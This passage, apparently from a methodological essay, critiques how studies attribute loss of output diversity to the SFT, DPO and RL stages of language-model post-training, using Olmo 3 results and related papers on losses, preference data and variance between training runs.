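The smaller differences might reflect a different choice of checkpoints, since the text doesn't specify which ones its shares compare. The final Think model doesn't explain them, because its shares are 70–71% for the mathematics tasks, 65% for MBPP and 95% for IFEval. The text's 38% for MBPP looks like a slip, as it equals 100% minus 62%. If so, most of the narrowing on MBPP happened among correct programs, the opposite of what the text suggests.

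The share $r$ is easy to misread as part of a single drop, when it actually compares two different drops. If a model is rarely right, pairs of correct answers make up a tiny fraction of all pairs, so $D_c$ could fall a long way and barely affect $D_a$. On HumanEval, $r$ is about a tenth, but correct programs lost about a quarter of their variety, with $D_c$ falling 26% from its starting value.

The meaning of "correct" also varies by task. On IFEval, a response is correct if it obeys the format instructions. A base model's response that keeps to a word limit but wanders off the subject would pass, and the off-topic text would still count as variety. The 91% is therefore an upper estimate of the useful variety lost. A similar problem could affect mathematics if a base model gives the right answer and then continues with another exercise.

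Recomputing each stage's share from $D_c$ is more useful for attribution. The next table shows the recomputed shares for Instruct beside the published ones. Negative numbers are gains.

| Task | SFT, all | SFT, correct | DPO, all | DPO, correct | RL, all | RL, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 73% | 11% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 3% |
| MBPP | 62% | 50% | 13% | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| IFEval | 51% | 49% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
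| GSM8K | 39% | 27% | −21% | −29% | 37% | 47% |
| MATH-Algebra | 10% | 8% | 42% | 36% | 9% | 8% |
| MATH-Geometry | 9% | 3% | 42% | 40% | −2% | −3% |

When only correct answers are counted, SFT goes from causing nearly all of the loss on HumanEval to tying with DPO for the largest share. On GSM8K, the stage with the largest loss changes from SFT to RL. The leading stage stays the same on the other four tasks. Think's result is more robust. On the five tasks other than HumanEval, its SFT stage still removed between 45% and 70% of the diversity among correct answers, so better accuracy doesn't fully explain its large SFT loss.

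### Three accuracies for one base model

The HumanEval result depends on what the base model got wrong, but Karouzos and colleagues report two different accuracy figures for that model. They also report inconsistent accuracy figures for some of the RL-Zero models.

| Model | Single-attempt accuracy, code results | At least one of 16 correct | Accuracy, diversity results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.6% | 14.0% | 18% |
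| RL-Zero, general | 2.5% | 28.0% | 33% |
| RL-Zero, code (Olmo 3.1) | 66.5% | 89.6% | 67% |
| Final Instruct | 81.2% | 98.2% | 81% |

The first two rows can't both come from the same samples and the same grader. If the base model solved only 14% of the tasks at least once in 16 attempts, its average accuracy over those attempts can't be above 14%. Either the samples or the grading must have changed between the two tables.

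Ettinger and colleagues report a third figure for the same model, 49.1%, as well as higher scores on MBPP (43.6% against about 24%) and GSM8K (75.5% against 56%). Scores always vary somewhat with the settings, but a gap of at least 31 points on HumanEval suggests that the set-up made the base model fail at tasks it could do.

The RL-Zero results support the same conclusion. Longer RL on code raised the model's score from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval, but only from 23.9% to 25.4% on MBPP, which also asks for short Python programs. If RL had taught the model to program, its MBPP score should have improved by more. It seems more likely that the model learned to present its HumanEval answers in a form the grader could run.

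Code extraction is another plausible cause, besides the prompt format. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found it hard to extract programs from surrounding prose, especially with base models. They wrote a tool that collects the target function and any helper functions and imports it needs. A grader without such a tool might reject a correct function because the model kept writing after it.

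If this happened, the base model's $D_a$ of 0.411 partly measures how badly the test suited it, and the 73% loss at SFT partly measures how well SFT taught the expected layout. A researcher can easily check this by regrading the saved responses with a more tolerant extractor, reading 50 of the failures, and comparing the base model's accuracy with the developer's figure before computing any diversity scores.

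### Different prompts behind each score

Filtering for correctness also creates a confound, because prompts with fewer than two correct answers drop out, and different checkpoints lose different prompts. By the first grading in the table above, the base model solved at most 23 of the 164 HumanEval tasks even once, while the final Instruct model solved 161. If the 18% figure is right, the base model must have solved at least about 30. Either way, the base model's $D_c$ may describe a small and probably easier group of tasks.

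An invented example shows how this can hide a loss. Half of the prompts are easy and half are hard.

| Checkpoint | $D_c$ on easy prompts | $D_c$ on hard prompts | Reported $D_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.10 | Too few correct answers | 0.10 |
| After SFT | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The reported scores are equal, but diversity fell by 40% on the prompts that both checkpoints can solve. The one-tenth share for HumanEval is too low if easy programming tasks have fewer distinct solutions, and it could be too high if the base model happened to succeed on tasks with many solutions.

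On CRUXEval, filtering out wrong answers raised the diversity score after Instruct's DPO stage. $D_a$ was 0.068 and $D_c$ was 0.168, so the correct answers appeared more than twice as varied as all the answers. Either the prompts that passed the filter had more varied answers than the rest, or the wrong answers to a prompt were more alike than the right ones. Karouzos and colleagues interpret $D_a - D_c$ as the variety that errors contributed, but that interpretation doesn't work when the difference is negative.

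The number of correct answers also affects diversity scores. Two correct answers form one pair, while 15 form 105, so a weak checkpoint's scores are much noisier. The average distance between pairs doesn't drift systematically with sample size, but other measures do. If every pair of answers is 0.135 apart, the Vendi score rises from 1.28 for two answers to 1.81 for eight and 2.04 for 15. On GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues compare a Vendi score of 1.7 for the base model, which had about 8.5 correct answers per prompt, with scores of 1.3 to 1.6 for models that had about 15. The gap would probably be wider if the models had equal numbers of correct answers.

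The share of distinct answers moves in the opposite direction. Shypula and colleagues found that it could fall sharply as they added samples from the same model, since a model eventually runs out of new answers. With four equally likely solutions, an average of 68% of answers would be distinct in a set of four samples, but only 26% in a set of 15.

Both problems have the same remedy:

1. Choose a number of correct answers, such as four, and keep only the prompts on which every checkpoint in the comparison has at least that many.
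2. Draw four correct answers at random from each checkpoint for each of those prompts, compute the diversity, and average over many draws.
3. Resample the prompts to estimate the uncertainty, and report how many prompts remain.

The result applies only to prompts that the weakest checkpoint can solve, so a claim about hard problems needs more attempts per prompt. To average four correct answers, a model needs about 250 attempts at 1.6% accuracy but about eight at 49%, which is another reason to fix the base model's test set-up first. This restriction should exclude few GSM8K prompts, because every model solved at least 94% of them at least once.

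### Quality and variety in open-ended answers

A story has no correct answer, so researchers need another way to exclude bad stories. Shypula and colleagues propose effective semantic diversity, which counts only the variety among good outputs. They tested it on models built from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, including the Tulu models, which have separate SFT and DPO checkpoints. Tulu 3 also has later RL checkpoints.

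For programs, they rewrote 108 competition problems as open-ended requests that describe the input and ask for any function that processes it. They sampled 32 programs per request and counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the tests. The score is the number of distinct valid programs divided by 32.

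RL models scored about 2.5 standard deviations above SFT models on this measure, while DPO models did not differ significantly from SFT models (p = 0.27). Among valid programs alone, models trained on preferences or with RL generally produced more duplicates than SFT models did. Where they scored higher, it was because many more of their programs worked.

Someone who samples 32 programs wants to know how many different usable ones to expect, and training can increase that number even while it makes the usable programs less varied. These two effects are easy to confuse. Attributing diversity loss to a stage usually means measuring the loss of variety among usable programs, which only the valid-only comparison does.

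For stories, the researchers used 100 prompts from WritingPrompts and had GPT-4.1 mini rate both the quality $V$ of each story and the similarity of each pair, on scales from 0 to 1. The effective distance between two stories $g$ and $g'$ is

$$d(g,g') = V(g) \times V(g') \times \big(1 - \text{Sim}(g,g')\big)$$

There is no cut-off, so a mediocre story still counts a little. The next table shows the raw scores (out of 100) for one lineage, Tulu 3 at 8 billion parameters, averaged over the study's three prompt formats.

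| Checkpoint | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
| SFT | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| RL | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |

DPO causes the largest loss of diversity if quality is ignored. If the measure includes quality, SFT doubles the base model's diversity and the later stages barely change it.

Shypula and colleagues make the stronger claim that preference-tuned models have greater effective diversity than SFT models. For stories, they report an advantage over SFT of 0.96 standard deviations for DPO and 2.76 for RL. Their raw scores don't fit this. When models are matched by base model and prompt format, DPO beats SFT in only six of 12 comparisons, and RL beats it in four of nine. The improvement from base to SFT is much clearer, appearing in 11 of 12 comparisons.

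The result also depends on the judge. If GPT-4.1 mini is biased toward the tidy style of an AI assistant, it will overrate stories from the later checkpoints, and multiplying two quality scores magnifies the error. Suppose it overrated DPO stories by 10% and rated SFT stories fairly. Correcting for this would cut DPO's effective diversity from 19.2 to 15.8, and DPO would appear to cause an 18% loss. The judge's similarity ratings could add an error in the other direction if it rates two stories in the same style as more alike than they are.

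To test for this bias, a researcher could have an editor rewrite base-model stories in assistant-like prose without changing the plot, then see whether the ratings rise. Blind human ratings of a sample of stories would also help. Agreement with Karouzos and colleagues on story quality wouldn't rule out the bias, because they also used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

Comparing a model's stories with human ones doesn't require a judge. As well as recall, Peeperkorn and colleagues measured precision, the share of a model's stories that fall within the region of embedding space occupied by human stories. Instruction-tuned models had higher precision and lower recall than base models. The higher precision suggests that post-training removed some unrealistic stories, and the lower recall suggests that the remaining ones covered less of what people write. Removing bad stories alone shouldn't reduce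 that coverage much, although a few strange stories can inflate a base model's recall if the method draws a wide region around each one.

### Gains from repeated sampling

If a model's variety is useful, sampling it several times should help. One test is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among 16 attempts. On GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues found that majority voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. They attribute the small gain to Think giving 16 nearly identical correct answers.

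Think also had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time. Majority voting can't succeed on a question that the model never answers correctly, and no model solved more than 97% of the questions in 16 attempts. Think could therefore have gained at most about four points, while the base model could have gained up to 39.

Comparing models with similar accuracy is fairer. On MATH-Algebra, Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero mathematics model were both correct about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied as Think's, and it gained 15 points from voting, while Think gained 7.

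Even that comparison doesn't show that varied correct answers caused the larger gain, because voting counts only final answers. Suppose two models are each right 40% of the time and always use the same method when they are right. One spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers, so the right answer usually wins the vote. The other gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, so that answer usually wins. Voting therefore helps mostly when a model's errors differ from one another. The second pattern occurred on TruthfulQA, where voting lowered every model's accuracy because the models tended to agree on a misconception.

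For programs, Pass@k is a better test, since one working program is enough. On HumanEval, 16 attempts raised Instruct's success rate from 81.2% to 98.2% and Think's from 87.7% to 95.7%. The extra attempts recovered 90% of Instruct's single-attempt failures and 65% of Think's. Think nevertheless had the higher embedding diversity, 0.117 against 0.093. Syntax-tree distance among correct programs gave the opposite ranking, 0.593 for Instruct and 0.531 for Think, which matches Instruct's larger gain from extra attempts. On this task, a researcher who ranked the two models by embedding diversity would have picked the one that benefits less from extra attempts.

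## Separating a stage from its data, its starting checkpoint and its order

Suppose a researcher has matched the prompts and sampling settings, removed the wrong answers, and still finds that diversity halves at SFT. The cause could be the objective (the quantity that training minimizes), the examples, the length of training or the starting checkpoint. A developer can change each of these separately, and changing any one might have prevented the drop.

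### The actual path of Olmo 3 Instruct

The 38% diversity loss that Karouzos and colleagues attribute to Instruct's SFT covers two rounds of fine-tuning, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint. The table separates the two rounds by tracking the weights in the order they were trained.

| Step | Base diversity retained afterwards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | |
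| Think SFT | 38% | −62 |
| Instruct SFT | 62% | +24 |
| Instruct DPO | 39% | −23 |
| Instruct RL | 34% | −5 |

The ledger lists a 38% loss for Instruct SFT, but on this path that stage restored 24 points. A developer who relied on the ledger and replaced the Instruct SFT examples would be changing the only step here that raised average diversity.

The corrected path also makes the comparison between Instruct's SFT and DPO more reliable, because the two stages change diversity in opposite directions and neither direction depends on the base model.

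The 24-point average combines two very different groups of tasks. Eight tasks regained 26 to 59 points, while the other seven changed by −9 to +10. On IFEval and WildBench, the second round of SFT reduced diversity further. Karouzos and colleagues report that Instruct SFT recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, but only GSM8K is near that figure. Every other task recovered either more than half of its loss or less than a fifth.

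The six tasks that regained the most are also the six on which DPO caused the largest losses in the published ledger. The quality columns give the win rate against a reference summary for the two news tasks and accuracy for the others.

| Task | Diversity: Think SFT | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO | Quality: Think SFT | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.119 | 0.327 | 0.158 | 10% | 9% | 8% |
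| MATH-Algebra | 0.054 | 0.132 | 0.071 | 76% | 56% | 51% |
| CRUXEval | 0.095 | 0.218 | 0.068 | 19% | 32% | 33% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.083 | 0.223 | 0.075 | 97% | 20% | 95% |
| XSum | 0.090 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 96% | 52% | 94% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.107 | 0.179 | 0.096 | 50% | 26% | 23% |

On all six, DPO brought diversity back to within 0.04 of its value after Think SFT. So DPO mostly removed diversity that the second round of SFT had just added.

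Some of that variety was not worth keeping because it came with worse output. On CNN/DailyMail, the summaries became much worse at Instruct SFT, and their win rate fell below the base model's 48%. DPO then restored the quality but removed the variety. Accuracy also fell on the mathematics tasks, but diversity among correct answers rose from 0.051 to 0.110 on MATH-Algebra and from 0.080 to 0.140 on MATH-Geometry, so errors can't account for the whole recovery in diversity.

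Another part of the gain at Instruct SFT comes from the switch from reasoning first to answering directly. When the Think SFT checkpoint has to answer directly, it retains about 46% of the base model's diversity instead of 38%, which cuts the gain from 24 points to about 16. On CNN/DailyMail and TL;DR, the Think SFT checkpoint without its reasoning is already more varied than the Instruct SFT checkpoint.

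### What the two lineages show about data

Karouzos and colleagues argue that their test with suppressed reasoning rules out output format as an explanation, and that the difference between Think and Instruct therefore reflects data composition. But even if format played no part, the starting checkpoint changed along with the data. Only two of the four possible combinations of starting checkpoint and SFT dataset exist.

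| Starting checkpoint | Think SFT data | Instruct SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38% retained | Not trained |
| Think SFT | Not trained | 62% retained |

Either of two missing runs would help. One would train the base model directly on the Instruct data. If that also left 62%, the starting checkpoint would hardly matter and the data would be the better explanation. If it left 80%, the first round of SFT would have caused a lasting loss of diversity. The other run, a second round on the Think data, would show whether further training raises diversity regardless of the data.

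The data also differ in several ways at once. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to avoid distilling from only one or two teacher models when diversity matters. That may be good advice, but they didn't vary the number of teachers while keeping everything else the same.

They write that the difference between the lineages after DPO reflects "the upstream SFT state more than DPO data differences". If so, the SFT data may have indirectly affected how much diversity was lost during DPO, through the checkpoint it produced. But the two lineages also used different DPO data. Training each SFT checkpoint on the other lineage's preference pairs would separate the effect of the starting checkpoint from that of the DPO data.

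### Floor effects

To see how far a floor on diversity could distort the ledger, suppose DPO always moves diversity a fraction $k$ of the way towards that floor, $F$:

$$D_{\text{after}} = F + (1-k)(D_{\text{before}} - F)$$

With $F = 0.10$ and $k = 0.79$, DPO would take Think from 0.120 to 0.104 and Instruct from 0.190 to 0.119, which matches the measured averages. The same DPO effect would therefore appear in the ledger as a loss of about 5% for Think and 22% for Instruct.

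The match isn't evidence that a floor exists, because two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two results. A single floor for every task is also implausible, since Think's diversity after DPO was 0.052 on GSM8K and 0.205 on WritingPrompts. Results on individual tasks are more suggestive of a floor. On XSum, the two lineages had diversities of 0.090 and 0.282 before DPO and 0.064 and 0.083 after it.

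Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the similar final diversity of Think and Instruct that data composition affects how a model reaches the diversity floor but not where the floor is. The similarity is weaker evidence for this because both lineages descend from the Think SFT checkpoint, which could itself explain the similar endpoints.

The RL stage is a better test of the starting checkpoint's effect, because the developer used the same RL stage for both lineages. It added 4 points in Think and removed 5 in Instruct. The method alone can't explain these opposite changes, although the lineages also differ in response style.

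### Order effects

When two stages can each reduce a model's diversity by a similar amount, most of the loss is attributed to whichever comes first. For example, a researcher might train one base model with SFT alone, with DPO alone, and with both.

| Training | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| SFT alone | 0.16 |
| DPO alone | 0.20 |
| Both, in either order | 0.12 |

The total loss is 70% of the base diversity, but the researcher could divide it in several ways.

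| Calculation | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger with SFT first | 60% | 10% |
| Ledger with DPO first | 20% | 50% |
| Average over both orders | 40% | 30% |
| Diversity regained by leaving the stage out | 20% | 10% |

The average over all orders is called the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint result among contributors. It removes the advantage of coming last, and here it changes a six-to-one ratio to four-to-three.

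The last row may matter more to a developer. Removing SFT would recover only 20% of the base diversity, not the 60% implied by the usual accounting, because DPO would then reduce the diversity of a model that still had plenty. In this example, the developer would need to change both stages.

Real stages are harder to reorder. DPO might work badly on a base model that rarely answers the question, and its preference pairs may suit only the SFT checkpoint. The two orders could also end at different levels of diversity, leaving no single total loss to divide between the stages. Testing every order of three stages takes up to 15 trained checkpoints, while an ordinary lineage provides three. Leaving out one stage at a time requires less training and is often closer to the decision a developer has to make.

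### Whether RL-Zero was gentle or just weak

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, which could mean that RL does little harm or that these runs changed the model very little. Accuracy helps distinguish these explanations. The range in the table covers all six RL-Zero models.

| Task | Base | RL-Zero | Final Think | Final Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56% | 50–61% | 93% | 80% |
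| MATH-Algebra | 50% | 48–54% | 77% | 71% |
| MBPP | 24% | 24–25% | 44% | 38% |
| IFEval | 45% | 46–60% | 79% | 82% |

On mathematics and MBPP, the RL-Zero models barely improved on the base model, and some did worse. The mathematics model that the developer trained for more steps scored 55% on GSM8K, slightly below the base model. The RL-Zero models' high diversity on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of how RL would affect diversity in a run where the model learned as much as Think or Instruct did.

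The IFEval results are better evidence that RL can avoid reducing diversity. The score of the model trained with rewards for following instructions rose from 45% to 60%. Its embedding diversity also rose, from 0.349 to 0.397 overall and from 0.333 to 0.371 among correct answers.

On HumanEval, the longer-trained code model's accuracy rose sharply, perhaps largely because of how it laid out its code. Its diversity over all answers rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439, but its diversity among correct answers fell from 0.123 to 0.071, though the 0.123 is based on few problems. The syntax-tree distance between correct programs barely changed.

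Accuracy can miss changes in style, so researchers should also measure how far training moved the model. They can sample responses $y$ from the new model $\pi_k$ and compare each response's probability under the new model with its probability under the previous checkpoint:

$$KL(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi_{k-1}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k}\big[\log \pi_k(y) - \log \pi_{k-1}(y)\big]$$

If two stages each lose 7% of the diversity, the one that moves the model further from its starting checkpoint loses less diversity relative to the distance moved. Saving several checkpoints within each stage would let researchers compare SFT, DPO and RL at similar distances or similar gains in accuracy.

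### Changing the SFT objective

The most direct way to test a cause is to change one part of a stage and keep the rest fixed. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) did this for the SFT objective in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned the same models on the same instruction dataset, Alpaca, with several loss functions.

The standard loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$ for each token of the example response, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that token. It keeps pushing $p$ towards 1, even if other tokens would also make a good answer. The alternatives weaken this push:

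- **Focal loss** multiplies the standard loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, so tokens the model already predicts well count for less and rare patterns count for relatively more.
- **GEM** has the same effect on training as computing cross-entropy on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. With a sharpening temperature of 0.5 and two possible tokens, a probability of 0.80 would count as 0.94. The loss is nearly satisfied while the model itself still gives the other token a fair chance.
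- **TOFU**, their own loss, combines the two.

They also tested λ-PR, a loss from Verine and colleagues that ignores tokens once the model is confident about them. The table gives results for OLMo 2 13B. Lower Self-BLEU scores mean less shared wording. A language model rated quality from 0 to 5.

| Training | Self-BLEU, stories | Quality, stories | Self-BLEU, short prompts | Quality, short prompts |
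|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

With the same examples and starting checkpoint, TOFU avoided all the increase in shared wording on stories and about three quarters of it on short prompts, with a small loss of quality. Data composition therefore can't alone determine how much diversity SFT removes. λ-PR's very high diversity is less impressive because its quality was below the base model's on both tests.

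TOFU also did best on NoveltyBench, which uses a classifier to count meaningfully different answers, so the benefit extends beyond wording. Some of the benefit might still resemble a change of temperature. Klypa and Cherednichenko show that GEM's ideal solution is the cross-entropy solution at a different temperature, though they argue that real training stops before reaching it. Sampling the cross-entropy model at several higher temperatures would show how much of the gain requires a new loss.

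Their results also show how much the starting checkpoint affects the measured loss.

| Model | Story self-BLEU before SFT | After cross-entropy SFT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | +14.5 |
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | +11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | +11.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | +12.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | +11.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | −2.6 |

The six models began with very different scores and all ended between 22 and 25. On this test, the examples and the training loss seem to have set the final score, while the starting checkpoint determined how much diversity SFT appeared to remove. For Qwen3, SFT appeared to increase diversity slightly. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute this to Qwen3's earlier post-training, because the model kept trying to reason step by step even without an instruction template.

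For this kind of test, they recommend models that have only been pretrained, and they count OLMo 2 among them. However, OLMo 2's mid-training mix included instruction data, so even this baseline isn't entirely clean.

### Changing the preference data

In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) kept DPO and changed the preference pairs. They started from released instruction-tuned models and trained each version for the same number of steps.

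In the ReDiPO recipe, both the base model and the instruction-tuned model answer each prompt 16 times. The instruction-tuned model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, and filters remove unsafe or poor responses. The researchers then pair responses that a reward model scores similarly, and mark as preferred the one less like its nearest neighbour among the other answers. The pairs therefore mostly teach the model to prefer unusual answers, with quality held roughly equal.

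The table gives the number of meaningfully different answers in 10 attempts on NoveltyBench. Ordinary DPO used pairs chosen for a large difference in reward score. DivPO is an earlier method that prefers unusual answers among the high-scoring ones.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Ordinary DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
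| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

On Llama, DPO cut diversity by 29% with one set of preference pairs and raised it by 44% with another. The claim that "DPO reduces diversity" therefore applies to DPO with a particular kind of preference data. ReDiPO recovered 55–72% of the diversity gap between the instruction-tuned models and their base models. It largely preserved instruction-following scores, although Llama's accuracy on IFEval fell from 74% to 68%.

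In further tests on OLMo, the method of choosing pairs mattered more than the rewriting step. When Samuel and colleagues chose pairs at random from the same filtered responses, the score fell from 7.43 to 5.76, close to where the model started. Without the rewriting step, it fell to 6.64. They didn't test the recipe without any base-model responses, so it's unclear whether those responses are necessary. Because training began from finished models, the experiment also can't show how much diversity the original DPO stage removed.

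### Changing the preference method

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, took the opposite approach and compared several methods on the same data. They trained one SFT checkpoint of LLaMA-7B with four of them:

- PPO, an RL algorithm that uses a separate reward model
- DPO
- KTO, which learns from responses labelled as good or bad instead of from pairs
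- ORPO, which adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss

Embedding diversity fell below the SFT checkpoint's level with every method except ORPO. This may be because ORPO continues supervised training on example responses, which would keep it close to the SFT model. When the researchers averaged embedding diversity with measures of wording and entailment, the methods' scores were much closer.

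The four shared a starting checkpoint and data, so neither can explain the differences between them. The training settings could, because PPO's learning rate was 10 times DPO's and the methods also differed in how strongly they discouraged movement away from the SFT model. The drop from SFT is harder to interpret because the method changed and the researchers also added safety data that the SFT checkpoint had never seen.

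In their summary of *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (January 2026), Karouzos and colleagues say that how a model is adapted to a new domain matters more than the preference objective. That would be another reason not to assume that the named method is the cause of diversity loss.

### Variation between training runs

Even an experiment that changes a single factor can mislead if the researchers train each version only once. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples and in the responses the model samples during RL, so two runs of the same recipe will produce somewhat different models. The diversity of their outputs may differ too.

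Researchers often report a bootstrap interval, which they compute by repeatedly resampling the prompts with replacement and recalculating the average score. The interval shows how much the score depends on the choice of prompts. It doesn't show how much the score would vary between training runs, because every resample uses the same weights.

If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between training runs and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ the standard deviation between prompts, the variance of a score from one run and $N$ prompts is roughly

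$$\text{Var}(D) = \sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{N}$$

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term, the prompt error. With invented standard deviations of 0.015 across training runs and 0.07 across prompts, using 500 prompts would reduce the prompt error to about 0.003, and the score would look very precise. But the difference between two separately trained models would still have a standard deviation of about 0.02 from the training runs alone.

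Samuel and colleagues state that all their results come from single runs, with bootstrap intervals. Janiak and colleagues also obtained their intervals by resampling prompts. Karouzos and colleagues give no intervals in their diversity tables and compare one released checkpoint per stage.

Testing many tasks doesn't make up for having only one run. Think's RL stage raised embedding diversity on 13 of 15 tasks, but all 15 results come from the same run. Karouzos and colleagues observe that a model with low diversity on one task tends to have low diversity on all of them. A run that happened to produce unusually diverse outputs could therefore raise diversity on most tasks at once.

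The two RL-Zero code models are the closest that study comes to a repeated run. On Alpaca, the first kept 56% of the base model's diversity and the second kept 98%. The second was trained for more steps, so the gap may not be due to chance. But such a large gap between two models trained with code rewards makes it hard to accept the paper's suggestion that the type of reward predicts how much diversity survives, with code rewards reducing it most.

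Think SFT removed at least 45% of the diversity on every task, and ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to produce a loss that large. The average changes of 4 or 5 points at the RL stages are much less certain.

The remedy is to repeat the stage from the same checkpoint with different random seeds and treat each run as one observation. With the invented standard deviation of 0.015, the 95% interval around the mean would be about ±0.037 for three runs and ±0.019 for five. Repeating SFT on 2.3 million reasoning traces would take a lot of compute, but repeating a small DPO experiment would not. Samuel and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and needed at most about five GPU-hours per run, so four more runs of one version would take at most about 20 GPU-hours.
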